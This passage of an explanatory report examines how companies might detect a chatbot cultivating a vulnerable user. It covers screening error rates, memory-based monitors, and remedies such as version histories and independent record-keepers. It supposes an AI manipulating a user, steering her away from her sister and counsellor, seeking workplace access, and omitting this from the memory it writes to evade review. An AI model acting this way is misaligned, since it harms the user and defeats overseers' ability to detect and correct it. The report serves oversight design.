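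All of these rates are assumptions. The calculation also assumes that the two programs make mistakes independently, so the second is no more likely to misjudge an innocent account when the first one has. This is probably too optimistic, because the people whom a memory check wrongly flags would tend to be lonely and to rely heavily on the chatbot, and their transcripts may look like cultivation too. The third row of the table shows the result if the transcript reader wrongly flags 5% of these people instead of 0.5%. Each of the other variations also changes one thing from the first row.

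| Assumption | Real cases found | False alarms | Real cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 570 | 500 | 430 |
| No memory check; the program reads all 10 million transcripts | 950 | 50,000 | 50 |
| Transcript reader wrongly flags 5% of innocent accounts | 570 | 5,000 | 430 |
| Memory check catches only 20% | 190 | 500 | 810 |
| Only 10 users are being cultivated | 6 | 500 | 4 |

The second row shows that without the memory check, the company would find 380 more real cases but raise a hundred times as many false alarms. If every transcript were as long as Nina's, reading all of them would cost about $24 million, compared with under $300,000 for checking every memory and then reading only the flagged transcripts.

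Agencies that screen their own staff for spies have the same problem. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives the example of 10,000 employees, 20 of whom are serious security violators. A lie detector set to catch 16 of them would also implicate about 1,600 innocent employees, even if it were more accurate than real polygraphs are likely to be. The council calls the number of false alarms per correct detection the "false positive index". The index is 100 in this example and 167 for the memory check above. The council found that it depends far more on how common the offence is than on the accuracy of the test or the threshold for failing it.

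No public case of cultivation by an AI exists, so the true number may be zero. The two programs would then still flag 500 people, all wrongly. A flag should therefore lead only to a closer reading, not to a warning to the user or a report outside the company. The council also warned that screening can create a false sense of security, which could happen here if managers took a low number of flags as proof that the chatbot was safe.

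Little real data exists to check the assumed rates. Even 60% may be too high for a program that reads only memories, because memories leave out so much. False alarms could also become more common over time, since more memories will look like Nina's if more people come to rely on chatbots for ordinary reasons. Among Claude conversations that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues found that the share with at least moderate signs of potential harm appeared to grow between late 2024 and late 2025, but they could not determine why.

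### When the AI writes its own record

The memory check's 60% catch rate is treated as fixed in the calculation, but it depends on what the memory contains, and in some products the AI being checked writes the memory. An AI that was cultivating Nina would have a reason to leave out anything that might reveal this. The check would then fail most often in the cases it was meant to find. If it caught 20% instead of 60%, the company would miss 810 cultivated users, and the transcript reader could not make up for this because it would never receive the accounts the check missed.

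The accuracy Dash and colleagues measured doesn't rule out concealment, because it doesn't count omissions and comes from chats where ChatGPT had no known reason to hide anything.

A monitor also can't treat a gap in the record as a sign of guilt, because memory systems leave out a great deal for ordinary reasons. *Personalize-then-Store* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains that designers train these systems to keep what should help in later conversations, within a fixed limit. In the paper's test data, an invented user's history can run to a million tokens, from which the system should keep at most 146 facts about the user's circumstances and projects. The paper also reports tests of a filter that skips one-off conversations entirely. Such a filter is sensible for an assistant that helps with recipes, but it might also skip the one conversation in which a chatbot talked somebody out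 of seeing a counsellor.

Long histories make the gaps worse in some systems. When Chen and colleagues padded their test conversations with irrelevant material until each user had about a million tokens, the share of important facts that Mem0 stored fell from 43% to 3%, while MemOS stored 82%. Nina's transcript would be about 800,000 tokens.

But MemOS was also the most likely to store things that only the assistant had said. Chen and colleagues had the assistant mention false details about the user, which the user neither confirmed nor denied. In the long conversations, MemOS ignored only 29% of these details. A thorough memory of this kind could record an AI's suggestions about Nina's sister as facts about Nina's life. A reviewer would then find the effects of the AI's influence in the record, but they would be mislabeled.

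### Remedies and how far they have come

Five changes would make a stored record harder for an AI to distort and easier for a reviewer to check.

| Remedy | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A separate author | Built, but only for signs that a user is in danger or dangerous |
| Preserved versions | Built for programmers' agents and, on some plans, for ChatGPT's saved memories |
| Links to source messages | Partly built in ChatGPT; researchers have tested fuller designs |
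| Entries on the AI's conduct | Proposed; researchers have tested summaries that cover both speakers, for another purpose |
| Random checks against transcripts | Researchers have done them in studies; OpenAI and Anthropic describe no routine ones for users' memories |

OpenAI's safety summaries show that a model separate from the chatbot can write notes about a conversation in a working product. For Nina, such a model would need different instructions, because the danger came from the AI's side of the conversation. It would also have to read the chats, which takes computing, but companies may already be doing part of this work. ChatGPT's background process already goes through users' past chats, and OpenAI said in June that it had cut the computing needed to run it for free users to about a fifth. A company could use similar software to write a second note for reviewers only. A model from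 another company would be more independent, but that company would also have to receive the user's conversations.

**Preserved versions.** If the software had kept the week 3 profile, a reviewer could compare it with the one from week 14 and see that Nina's sister had disappeared. Anthropic has built this for programmers who run their own agents on Claude. According to *Using agent memory*, every change to a stored memory creates a version that nobody can edit, labelled with the session that made the change and kept even if someone deletes the memory. A programmer can still blank out sensitive text in an old version while keeping the record of who changed what and when, which would ease the conflict between privacy and oversight. Each session's log also shows when the agent opened a memory file, so a reviewer can tell whether the agent had read an entry before acting.

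The version history would help with Nina's case only if the programmer had exported older versions along the way. Anthropic keeps the most recent versions regardless of age but may delete others after 30 days, and her case spans 14 weeks. The agent also writes its own memory, so the history would show only what the agent recorded.

Old versions matter partly because repeated rewriting distorts what a memory means. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, had language models condense stored memories over several rounds. They measured the share of memories that changed an event's status, for example from a plan to something that had happened. That share rose from 16% after the first extraction to 78% by the fourth round with Google's Gemma, and from 12% to 93% with Alibaba's Qwen. Other conditions also changed between rounds, so rewriting may not explain the whole increase. In Nina's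 record, "is thinking of cancelling the counsellor" could become "has given up counselling" before she had done anything.

**Links to source messages.** ChatGPT's Sources feature provides some of these links. Under the AI's message in week 13, it might have listed the April chat in which Nina said she wanted to be useful. It doesn't link each line of the profile to the messages it came from.

Researchers have built systems that keep more information about where memories came from. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) describes one that stores the original conversations and files apart from the software's conclusions about them, so that a mistaken conclusion can't overwrite the evidence. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) describes a design that labels stored items by source and role, because plain text tends to lose this information. The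 design improved scores on two tests of long-term memory. Neither paper tested whether a reviewer could catch an AI manipulating somebody.

A memory can also be linked to passages that do not support it. Liu and Zhao checked 400 memories that models had written about invented users against the passages attached to each one. The passages failed to support 42.5% of the memories in one set and 51% in the other. When Liu and Zhao added up to 12 more passages from earlier in the history, they found support for about 60% of these doubtful memories, but roughly a fifth of all the memories still lacked it. One recorded that a woman was building a sports academy with her friends' support, when she had only said that she hoped to found one and, separately, that her friends were supportive.

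The entry about Nina's sister has the same fault. Links to Nina's two messages would seem to confirm the entry, since she did say both things. A reviewer would also need a link to the message in which the AI gave one as the reason for the other.

Software is not yet reliable at catching such errors. Three models that Liu and Zhao used as checkers accepted between 59% and 90% of the unsupported memories, depending on the model and the method. More detailed questions can also make a checker reject correct memories. When the checkers had to confirm four additional details, all of them true, Gemma's acceptance of correct memories fell from 93% to 3%, while Qwen's hardly changed.

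**Entries on the AI's conduct.** These would make the most difference in Nina's case. Two might read:

- "Week 6: the assistant advised the user not to discuss the separation with her sister."
- "Week 13: the assistant asked the user who approves software at her workplace, after reminding her that she wanted to be useful."

A reviewer could read both in seconds and know which messages to open. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, proposes that stored memories also carry a record of what they later influenced. For the entry "User wants to feel useful to somebody", that record would point to the request in week 13, so the reviewer would see a harmless-looking preference next to the AI's use of it.

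Entries like these would need a separate author and, like a note on dependence, would have to stay out of the AI's input.

A company could choose accounts at random and have a person or an independent model compare the full chats with the stored record. With 400 accounts, it could estimate, to within about five percentage points, how often memories leave out something serious. If each transcript were as long as Nina's, a model could read all 400 for under $1,000.

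Random checks are much worse at finding individual victims. In the screening example, the memory check missed 400 cultivated users among 9.9 million accounts, or about one in 25,000. The company would have to read about 74,000 randomly chosen transcripts to have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, and with a false alarm rate of 0.5%, it would wrongly flag about 370 other people.

They could still expose an AI that edits its own record. If memories omitted an AI's requests for favours far more often than other events of similar importance, ordinary forgetfulness would be a poor explanation. Few randomly chosen chats would contain such requests, so the checkers would also need to include accounts they had learned of in other ways, such as through a complaint from a user's sister.
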